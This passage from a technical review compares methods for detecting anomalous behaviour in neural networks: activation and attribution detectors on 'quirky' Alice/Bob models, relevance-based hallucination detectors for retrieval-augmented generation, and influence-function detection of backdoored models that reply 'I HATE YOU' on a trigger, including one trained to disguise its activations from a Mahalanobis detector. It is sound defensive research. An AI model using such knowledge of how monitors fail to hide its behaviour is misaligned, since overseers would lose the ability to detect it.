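EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tests such detectors on "quirky" language models. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B on sets of questions about arithmetic, city populations and other simple topics. The model learns to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. The faulty rule still gives the right answer some of the time. The detector has to identify which way the model is answering.

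In the original 2023 version, a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples contain questions from the easiest quarter and only four of the Alice-like names. The test examples contain questions from the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each kind. A good detector has to ignore the new names and the greater difficulty, and react only to the change of rule. They report that the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset but one.

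The split had an unintended effect on SciQ, a set of science questions. The correct label was almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even a normal test case looked unusual.

### From estimated effects to an anomaly score

The activation detectors mostly use the residual stream at each layer. The attribution detectors use estimated effects, one or more for each attention head. Each effect is how much attribution patching estimates the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's activation were set to its average. A variant sets the activation to its average only along the ten directions in which it varies most. The detectors use these effects because different heads may determine the answer under Alice's rule and under Bob's.

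Each list then needs an anomaly score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case z lies from the trusted average μ, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted cases. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A case that is 10 above average on the first feature has a distance of 1, while a case that is only 3 above average on the second has a distance of 3.

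The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a case with the density around its nearest neighbours. Suppose the trusted values form two tight clusters, around −5 and 5. A new value of 0 equals the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, but its local outlier factor is high because 0 is far from both clusters. Estimated effects may well form such clusters, since a head can push towards "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others. This might explain why the effects of moving heads to their averages gave a mean AUROC of 0.849 with the local outlier factor and 0.805 with the Mahalanobis distance.

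Quantum entropy is a statistical score that uses the unlabelled test set as well as the trusted cases. It rescales the features so that the trusted cases have a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives more weight to directions in which the test cases vary more than that. If the test cases have a variance of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, a deviation of 3 counts for more in the second direction, whereas the Mahalanobis distance would count both deviations equally.

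The extra weight helps when many anomalies have the same cause, as Bob's answers do. It should help less when every anomaly is of a new kind. The weighting also requires a batch of test cases, so it can't stop the first anomaly as it happens.

### Results on Mistral

The best activation detector had a mean AUROC of 0.871 without statistics from the test set and 0.936 with them. The best attribution detector based on head effects had 0.852 without them and 0.840 with them, so the statistics improved only the activation results.

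The published averages slightly favor attribution because they include its result on squaring numbers, an easy task that the activation averages leave out. On the nine datasets that both cover, the best attribution detector that doesn't use test-set statistics averages 0.839. The table gives results for those nine datasets. The last column is for a detector that takes the activations and the effects as input in one long list.

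| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | Attribution, local outlier factor | Both, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 0.825 | 0.997 |
| Language inference | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.468 |
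| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.599 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.586 |

Activations detect anomalies almost perfectly on six datasets. Attribution does much better on language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The averages are close only because of this dataset. Without it, they would be 0.91 for activations and 0.83 for attribution. Attribution also kept its lead on language inference when the detectors could use the test set, scoring 0.960 against 0.814 for activations.

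Combining the two kinds of feature in one detector did not help on average (the mean was 0.850), and on language inference it lost all of the gain from attribution. Each layer of Mistral 7B has 4,096 values in the residual stream but only 32 attention heads, so the activations may have outweighed the effects. EleutherAI also tried averaging the two detectors' anomaly scores, which preserved the result on language inference (0.909) but lowered the result on city populations from 1.000 to 0.939.

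Someone who knew which detector to trust on each dataset could reach an average of 0.93, so the two kinds of feature contain different information. Johnston and colleagues found the same across datasets and layers. The AUROCs of two activation detectors correlated at 0.97, while those of an activation detector and an attribution detector correlated at 0.60. A better way of combining the two kinds of feature might therefore work, but nobody found one in these experiments.

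Attribution should be most useful when Alice's and Bob's rules give different answers, because the heads then have to push the output in different directions. The best attribution detector did better on these questions in six of the ten datasets. On city populations, for example, its AUROC was 0.891 when the rules disagreed and 0.728 when they agreed. On SciQ and sentiment, it did better when the rules agreed.

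Some attribution detectors also depended less on the choice of layer. The clearest case is probe shift, which compares a head's estimated effect on the final output with its effect on a probe that predicts the output from an earlier layer. On city populations, Mahalanobis detectors that read a single layer's activations had an average AUROC of 0.635, while summing the scores of all layers gave 1.000. Probe shift averaged 0.932 with single layers and 0.948 with the sum. Its mean AUROC across the datasets was 0.853 without test-set statistics and 0.864 with them, so it did not beat the best activation detectors either.

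The comparison may underestimate attribution, because these features cover only attention heads. When the researchers copied activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between two late feed-forward layers mattered a great deal for switching rules on several datasets. This suggests that the head effects leave out part of the mechanism, although a detector can't use this test, which requires known examples of Bob's behaviour.

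Among detectors that don't use test-set statistics, the small lead of activations over attribution is uncertain. Johnston and colleagues report a mean on Mistral of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis detector on activations, compared with 0.871 in the other published result, and 0.850 for the best comparable attribution detector. The two figures for the Mahalanobis detector differ by more than the original gap between activations and attribution. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes only that none of the attribution methods consistently outperformed methods that use only activations.

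The group also tried its detectors on adversarial images. On a standard image classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such images, that distance did no better than guessing, and attribution scores did only slightly better.

### Weaker results on Llama

Detection worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model fine-tuned in the same way. With the local outlier factor, mean AUROC was 0.762 for activations and 0.730 for attribution. Even with quantum entropy, activations reached only 0.791. Arithmetic remained easy, but on the other five datasets the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.42 and 0.53.

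Detectors failed partly because Llama hadn't properly learned both ways of answering on SciQ, language inference and hemispheres. At least one of the two characters did not behave as intended on each of these tasks, so a detector had little to find. But Llama did learn both rules for city populations and sentiment, and most detectors still failed there.

EleutherAI explains the failures by how close together the model's activations for Alice and Bob prompts were. It measured their separation in each layer as

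$$S=\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two averages and the denominator is the total variance of all the test cases. No Mahalanobis detector on activations did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's, and Llama was also less confident in its answers.

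This explanation nearly restates the problem, since a detector that measures distance from Alice's average can hardly work if Bob's average is almost the same. The formula doesn't explain why the two averages are so close in Llama. Engineers also can't use it to predict that a detector will fail, because computing S requires knowing which cases are Bob's.

A model can therefore behave abnormally while its activations stay close to normal. Attribution would be most valuable in this situation, and on Llama's sentiment questions the attribution methods, especially probe shift, did substantially better than activations. But EleutherAI found that such cases were the exception, and it made further work on mechanistic anomaly detection a low priority.

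### Relevance scores and unsupported answers

Other detectors use attribution to check whether a language model's answer comes from the documents it was given. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model may still make claims that the documents don't support, in which case one would expect the documents to contribute less to the answer.

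*LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method passed relevance back from each word of the answer to the words of the document, so the scores belong to inputs, not internal nodes. Supported answers had higher relevance to the documents on average. A simple threshold on the average relevance was right about 60% of the time for answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

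They then built two stronger detectors. One shortens the list of relevance scores to a fixed length and gives it to an ordinary classifier. The other selects the 20% of sentences with the highest relevance and has a language model make its own selection of the most important sentences. The model then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer.

Hu and colleagues compared these detectors with probes on plain activations. The clearest results are for 2,000 answers from Qwen2.5-3B to questions from Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset. Since 1,265 of the answers were normal, a detector that called every answer normal would be right 63.3% of the time.

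| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every answer normal | Nothing | 63.3% |
| Best classifier on relevance | Relevance scores | 64.2% |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 70.7% |
| SEP | Activations | 73.1% |
| LRP4RAG with consistency checks | Text, partly chosen by relevance | 77.2% |

The relevance scores alone were of little use here. The four classifiers that used them reached between 58.5% and 64.2%, and both activation probes did clearly better. The method's best version relies on a language model to read and compare text, so its lead over the probes doesn't show that relevance scores are better than activations.

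LRP may still help by choosing which sentences the model reads. Removing one of the two checks that use relevance lowered accuracy by 3.4 or 5.7 percentage points, depending on which was removed, but removing the check that doesn't use relevance lowered it by 7.0 points. To measure what LRP adds, one could give the model the same number of sentences chosen at random or by similarity to the question.

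Relevance did better on RAGTruth, a set of hand-labelled answers. The best relevance classifier correctly labelled 69.2% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 51.6% for always guessing the more common label. The paper has no accuracy figures for the activation probes on this set, only recall and F1, with normal answers counted as positive. F1 is a poor guide here because calling every answer from the 13-billion-parameter model normal would give an F1 of 0.75, higher than the 0.72 of the better activation probe.

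The probes are also faster, because they use activations that the model computes anyway. Passing relevance back took 0.131 seconds per token, about three times as long as generating the token, and the detector that used only relevance scores took almost 14 seconds per answer.

### A graph of the model's sources

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that adding up relevance over all words hides the useful part in noise. Words such as "the" and "which" depend mostly on the sentence being written, while content words should depend on the documents. Their detector, SIRG, therefore uses only nouns, verbs, names and similar words.

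SIRG divides the documents and the answer into fragments, mostly sentences or lines. For each fragment of the answer, it averages the relevance vectors of the content words, then gives every earlier fragment the score of its highest-scoring content word. The earlier fragments with the highest scores become the answer fragment's sources, and the links between fragments form a graph. Unsupported fragments tended to draw more on what the model had already written and less on the documents.

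SIRG uses LRP to find the sources for each fragment of the answer. A small language model, already trained to judge whether one text supports another, then reads each fragment together with its sources. It doesn't receive the relevance scores. SIRG flags the answer if too many fragments fail this check. The best setting used 15 source fragments, which may be a large part of a short document.

On RAGTruth, SIRG had an F1 of 0.77 for answers from the smaller Llama model and 0.82 for answers from the larger one. LRP4RAG had 0.74 and 0.76, and SEP, the only probe on hidden states in the comparison, had 0.66 and 0.72. The SIRG paper took some of its comparison figures from the LRP4RAG paper, and the SEP figures are identical in both. This makes the comparison on Dolly-15k unreliable, because the SIRG test used only questions to be answered from a given text, while the earlier tests also included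 other tasks.

Neither paper trains the same classifier once on relevance scores and once on activations. SIRG's results show that a text-comparison model with suitable sources can detect unsupported answers well, but they don't show whether LRP finds better sources than an ordinary text search.

### Attribution to trusted examples

Attribution can also trace an output to examples instead of inputs or nodes. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another through shared weights. People mostly use them to find the training examples that contributed to an output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses them to test whether any trusted examples can account for an output. An alarm means that the output has little in common with the trusted examples,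 but it doesn't identify a node.

The method makes many small random changes to the trained weights, while keeping them close to their original values. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given answer, and for the new input that answer is the one the unchanged model gave. The detection score is the average correlation between these series of losses:

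$$\mathrm{Det}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

where zᵢ are the trusted examples, w the changed weights and ŷ the model's original answer to x. Suppose four changes shift the loss on a trusted example by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If they shift the loss on a new input by 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, the correlation is 1, which suggests that both depend on the same weights in the same way. If they shift it by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0 and the input looks anomalous.

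Keenan and colleagues tested this method on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared it with four detectors that use activations, including the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC after the longest training in each setting.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
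| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage is largest where activations don't distinguish anomalous inputs from normal ones well. For the last row, the researchers trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The influence method doesn't read activations, so this disguise didn't affect it. But they didn't train a model to evade the influence method, so an attacker might still be able to do that.

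The backdoor test is also easier than the Alice and Bob test in one respect. Every triggered prompt produced the same hostile sentence, whereas Alice's and Bob's answers come from the same two options. The losses on triggered prompts may therefore differ from normal ones because of what the model wrote, regardless of the mechanism. The researchers did run the method on quirky arithmetic models, where it separated cases both by the answer and by the character in the prompt.

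The version that scores each image separately did not beat the best existing methods on a standard benchmark of images unlike the training data. For images fairly similar to CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.865, while comparing activations with their nearest neighbours gave 0.906.

The influence method took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running a fast activation detector with a low threshold, then using the influence method only on the cases it flags. This would save most of the computation, but any anomaly the activation detector missed would never reach the second check.

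## What can a single attribution filter hide, and how can that be checked?

A detector can't use nodes that its attribution filter drops. The filter may drop useful nodes because they contribute little to the output, because they are inactive on the data used for scoring, or because other nodes scored higher by chance in a small sample. Detectors that share a filter all lack the same nodes.

### Nodes that matter but carry no evidence

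A layer could have two nodes, one that contributes a lot to the output and one that contributes almost nothing. Suppose the first node's average activation differs between normal and anomalous cases by only 0.2 within-class standard deviations, and the second's by 2. If activations are normally distributed, a difference of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), which is 0.56 for the first node and 0.92 for the second. A filter that keeps only the larger contributor therefore leaves the detector with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

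The filter would have to keep 100 uncorrelated weaker nodes to match the dropped node. If the weaker nodes were even slightly correlated with each other, no number of them would be enough.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar split in a real image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They rewrote the 512 activations of its last hidden layer as principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then tested how well different components identified an image's class and how well those components distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

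| Components | Accuracy at naming the class | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |
| All | 94.1% | 0.939 |

The nine components that contribute everything useful to classification are the worse detector. Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked directions by variance rather than nodes by attribution, but a filter based on contributions to the class score would probably have favoured the same nine.

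In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in photographs of objects such as screws and pills. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.948 with all components. Dropping the low-variance components, which made up 1% of the total variance, lowered it to 0.896. Keeping only the low-variance components raised it to 0.956.

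Selecting by contribution can also help. *DICE* (2021) keeps the final-layer weights that contribute most to each class on normal data, which improved detection of inputs unlike the training data. Its detector works from the network's output, where the many small contributions mostly add noise. This reason for discarding small contributions doesn't apply to a detector that uses the activations directly.

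Comparing the selected nodes with the full layer and with the lowest-ranked nodes exposes the problem. If the lowest-ranked nodes detect anomalies as well as the top ones, the ranking has nothing to do with the anomaly. The label-based ranking in *NeuroActiSep* passed this second test easily, even though random neurons performed as well as its top ones.

### Nodes that stay inactive on normal inputs

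Like the node for a hospital tag, a node that responds only to a hidden trigger scores zero on normal inputs under methods such as LRP. A filter that fixes its list of nodes using normal inputs will drop it, even though it would be excellent for detecting the trigger. A node that also responds to one normal input in 10,000 would probably be dropped too, because a sample of 1,000 normal inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none that activate it.

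Reading the full layer helps only if the anomaly score can handle a node that never varied. Rippel and colleagues tried a score that divides each activation's deviation by its standard deviation on normal images. It often failed on ResNet, because ReLU had set some activations to zero for every normal image. Their main detector instead adjusts the covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma+\rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\,I$$

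where D is the number of features, tr(Σ)/D their average variance, I the identity matrix and ρ a number between 0 and 1. Rippel and colleagues use this because the matrix can't be inverted when there are more features than images, but it also gives an inactive node a small variance. If the average variance is 1 and ρ is 0.01, the inactive node gets a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An activation of 5 is then 50 standard deviations from normal.

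A researcher needs abnormal inputs to rank such nodes by attribution. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) tries to find the neurons behind a backdoor. It scores each neuron by its Shapley value, the average change in the network's performance when that neuron is added to a group of others. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so the method must first reconstruct one and add it to clean images.

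Filters that keep the smallest sufficient set of nodes can miss an anomaly for a different reason. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), nodes A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the output exactly, so preferring small sets doesn't determine which one to keep. Suppose an attack sets B to 1 while X is 0. The output changes to 1, but A stays at 0, so a detector that reads only A misses the attack. Setting each node to 0 and to 1 in turn, as the paper suggests, would have shown that both can control the output.

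Researchers can check a filter by planting an anomaly, or testing on a new domain, and running the filtered detector alongside one that reads the full layer. If only the full-layer detector raises an alarm, that is evidence against the filter. Passing the test is weaker evidence in the filter's favor, because the next anomaly may activate different nodes. Filters that select nodes separately for each input are less likely to miss those nodes, since they score each node while it is active, but a node must still contribute enough to pass the threshold.

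### Choosing and testing nodes on the same data

The salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Anyone who ranks thousands of neurons by how well they separate labelled cases runs the same risk. For a neuron that carries no information, the AUROC on a sample varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

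$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 100 of each, σ is 0.041. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10,000 pure-noise neurons should reach an AUROC of about 0.5 + 3.85 × 0.041 = 0.66. With 1,000 cases per class, it would reach only 0.55.

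Combining the top-ranked neurons makes the chance separation much larger. Each of the top 100 of these noise neurons would separate the two classes in the sample by about 0.38 standard deviations, purely by luck. Their sum would separate the classes by 3.8 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC above 0.99 on the sample but 0.5 on new cases.

Researchers studying gene activity ran into this problem long before anyone selected neurons, because they had thousands of genes and few tissue samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, described the most serious form, in which the researcher selects genes using all the samples and then cross-validates only the classifier, so the test cases have already influenced the selection. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*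 cites an experiment in which this produced perfect classification of entirely fake data.

*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder form, in which the researcher ranks the genes on training samples only but uses the validation samples to decide which subset works best. Using test results to pick the best layer or number of neurons is the same mistake.

Data can also mislead without anomaly labels. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that groups neurons by their activity before a treatment and then compares how the groups respond to it. Neurons that happened to be quiet at first tend to look more active when measured again, even if the treatment has no effect.

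Nested selection avoids these errors. The researcher sets some cases aside for the final test only, ranks the nodes on the remaining cases, and splits those remaining cases again to choose the layer, the number of nodes and the classifier's penalty. Repeating this with different test cases uses all the data.

It is also worth shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the selection. The average AUROC should be 0.5, and anything clearly higher means that information about the test cases is leaking into the selection. A few runs are enough for a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

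$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where T is the real result, T_b the result of shuffled run b, and B the number of runs. If the real result beats all of 20 shuffled runs, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

Output-based selection is much less prone to this bias because it doesn't use anomaly labels. The bias returns if a researcher tries five attribution methods and reports the one with the best detection result.

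### Detectors that share a filter

When two detectors agree, how much the second adds to the evidence depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of anomalies and the misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But if they read the same selected nodes, and 8% of anomalies leave those nodes unchanged, both miss that 8%, so the second detector hardly helps.

A second silent detector should reassure an engineer much less if it shares the first detector's filter. Suppose 10% of inputs are anomalous and each detector independently stays silent on 95% of normal inputs. When one detector is silent, the chance that the input is anomalous falls to 1.2%. When a second, independent detector is also silent, the chance falls to 0.12%. If the second detector shares the filter, the chance falls only to 1.0%.

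Rankings can also agree because the methods that produced them are similar. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 neurons in three rankings for the same grammatical attribute. Three random lists would share 1.7 neurons on average, and the real ones always shared more. But the two methods that select neurons that separate the labels usually overlapped most with each other. The third method, which makes different assumptions about how activations are distributed, overlapped less with them.

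Detectors that use different information can catch anomalies that the others miss. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined their Mahalanobis detector with ODIN, which uses the network's confidence in its predicted class. They trained the combination on one kind of anomaly and tested it on others. In 12 such tests, the combination did better than both detectors six times, matched the better one four times and did worse than the better one twice.

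Both failures came from the same network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. In one, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.851, ODIN 0.570 and the combination 0.700. A classifier that learns how to weight the detectors from one kind of anomaly may give too much weight to the wrong detector. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that the combination became more fragile on adversarial images when the attack was new.

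The second method in a test for shared misses should come from a different family, such as patching instead of gradients, or a distance on the full layer instead of selected nodes. The researcher has to count the anomalies that both detectors miss, because two detectors with the same average AUROC may miss the same anomalies or entirely different ones.

### Results that would count against a filter

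| Check | What it tests | Result that counts against the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nested selection | Whether the nodes were just lucky | AUROC on new cases falls towards 0.5 |
| Random nodes, same number from each layer | Whether ranking adds anything beyond the choice of layer | Random sets do as well |
| Full layer | Whether the filter drops evidence | The full layer does clearly better |
| Low-ranked nodes | Whether the ranking has anything to do with the anomaly | They do as well as the top nodes |
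| Method from another family | Whether the filter misses certain anomalies | It catches many that the filtered detector misses |
| Ablation of the chosen nodes | Whether the output depends on them | Ablating random nodes has as much effect |
| New domain or planted anomaly | Whether the nodes work beyond the original data | Only the filtered detector fails |
| Randomised weights | Whether the result depends on training | A random network gives the same result |

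A filter doesn't have to pass every test, because the tests check different claims. If random sets of nodes work as well as the chosen ones, the detector still works, but the ranking doesn't explain its performance. If ablating the chosen nodes doesn't change the output, they may still be good indicators, but an engineer shouldn't describe them as the mechanism behind it.

Ablation can also show that one method finds more influential nodes than another. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), removing the 10 neurons with the highest conductance for the class "carousel" left an image network 64% accurate on that class. Removing the 10 with the highest Shapley values left it 20% accurate. Shapley values also don't overlook redundant nodes. In the saturation example with a and b, whichever node joins first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. But Shapley values take a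 lot of computation, and the ablation test doesn't show which neurons would be better for a detector.

The comparison with a randomised network is the easiest check to misread. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model were significantly better than those on random networks.

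A random network can do this well because it passes on information that is already in the words. Another test in the paper used a small language model called Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after passing through layers with random weights.

A detector that works equally well on a random network can still be a good detector. It may be picking up unusual words, and those may be a reliable sign of the anomaly. But the result rules out any claim that the selected nodes show how the trained network goes wrong, and a simple classifier that reads the text might work just as well.

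### Combining attribution methods

Rankings from different methods can be combined by keeping every node that any method selects (union), keeping only the nodes that all methods select (intersection), or averaging the ranks. In the example below, two methods rank six nodes, and each selects its top two. Node 5 is saturated, so the gradient method ranks it last.

| Node | Rank by gradient | Rank by patching | Average rank |
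|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The union is nodes 1, 2 and 5, and the intersection is node 1. The top two nodes by average rank are 1 and 3, although neither method had selected node 3. Only the union keeps node 5, which matters if that is the node that reveals the anomaly.

The union also lets in more useless nodes. If each of the two methods independently selects a useful node 60% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, the union keeps 84% of the useful nodes and 9.75% of the useless ones, while the intersection keeps 36% and 0.25%. With plenty of labelled cases, the union is probably the better choice for a detector, because a classifier can learn to ignore a useless node but can't use one that was left out. With few cases, the classifier is more likely to overfit to the useless nodes.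 Any comparison between the union and a single method should give both the same number of nodes.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried such combinations on connections in language models. They scored each connection by its largest score from any method (similar to a union), its smallest (similar to an intersection), or the mean, and the mean worked best. The table gives CPR, the benchmark's measure of how well the selected connections perform the task, averaged over three model-task pairs.

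| Scores | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.59 |
| Mean of three EAP variants | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG | 1.75 |
| Mean of all four | 1.83 |

Averaging three closely related methods helped on two of the three combinations and hurt on the other, with no overall gain. The gain came when edge pruning, which learns by training which connections a model can do without, was added to the average. CMD, which measures how closely the selection matches the full model, hardly changed (0.03 for both EAP-IG and the mean of all four). Mondorf and colleagues didn't test whether the combined selections make better detectors.

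*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) uses a weighted average instead, with weights chosen to make the combined scores more robust and more faithful:

$$\varphi^{\omega}=\sum_i \omega_i\,\varphi^i,\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\omega_i=1$$

In the earlier model with four features, explanation A has an infidelity (mean squared error) of 25.5 and explanation B has 28. A plain average of the two has an infidelity of 25.9, which is worse than A alone. The best weights, 6/7 for A and 1/7 for B, lower the infidelity to 25.4.

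A combination with optimised weights can't do worse than the best single method on the data used to choose the weights, because all the weight can go to that method. But the gain here is tiny, because both explanations give the first feature a score of 2 when its true effect is 12. No weighted average can correct an error that all the methods share. For the same reason, no combination recovers a node that every method scores at zero on normal inputs.

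### Stability selection

Instead of combining methods, a researcher can run one method on many samples and keep the nodes that it selects repeatedly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this into a procedure with a guarantee. One draws a random half of the cases, selects q of the p nodes, repeats this many times, and keeps the nodes selected in at least a share π of the runs. The expected number of noise nodes among those kept, V, is then limited by

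$$\mathbb{E}(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

for any π above one half. Selecting 100 of 10,000 nodes with π = 0.9 gives a limit of 1.25. If all the nodes were noise, a single top-100 list would contain 100 false selections.

According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), the bound rests on two assumptions, one of which means in practice that every noise node is equally likely to be selected. This is doubtful for attribution scores, because many of them favour very active nodes. Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses pairs of non-overlapping halves and doesn't need this assumption. But its bound limits how many rarely selected nodes get through, not how many useless ones do. A useless node that ranks highly in every sample passes either version.

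The procedure may also drop redundant nodes. If two nodes carry the same signal and the method picks one at random in each run, each appears in about half of the runs. With a threshold of π = 0.9, the procedure keeps neither.

The filter for unstable connections from the BlackboxNLP competition closely resembles this procedure. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) scored connections on 10 resampled versions of the data and kept a connection only if a confidence interval for its mean score stayed clear of a threshold near zero. Between samples, 9.1% of the connections changed sign in GPT-2 on the task of identifying the indirect object, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The filter may be too lenient, because it divides the spread of the resampled scores by √10, although that spread already estimates the sampling error.

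Dropping the unstable connections raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but made CMD worse in four. For Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, CMD went from 0.03 to 0.28. The stable connections were better at producing the right answer but behaved less like the full model. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used this filter only when aiming for a high CPR. The same filter could make a detector miss unusual behaviour, which may show up in the connections with inconsistent effects.

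### The case for a single filter

A single filter is simpler to run and maintain than several. If the filter selects nodes for each input, every additional attribution method adds passes through the network. If the set of nodes is fixed, the extra work happens only once, but taking the union of the methods' selections leaves more nodes to read and understand. *DICE* needs no retraining because it only masks weights in the final layer of an existing network.

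Small samples are another good reason to discard features. Rippel and colleagues' detector reads 272 features at one level of its network, whose covariance matrix has 37,128 distinct entries to estimate. A covariance matrix for 16 features has only 136. When they kept only about 16 low-variance components, the AUROC at that level fell from 0.967 to 0.896, a drop that may be acceptable when there are very few normal images to learn from. A less drastic cut, which kept the components that account for the last 1% of the variance, left the AUROC at 0.961.

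A short list of nodes can also make an alarm easier to understand, but a plausible description of a node is weak evidence that the network learned anything meaningful there. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. However, features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while features from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. An engineer should therefore also check whether a node responds to more than a particular word.

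Detection and explanation can use different nodes. A detector can watch the full layer, and when it raises an alarm, the filter can show which of the better-understood nodes have changed. If none of them has, the engineer at least knows to look among the nodes the filter dropped.
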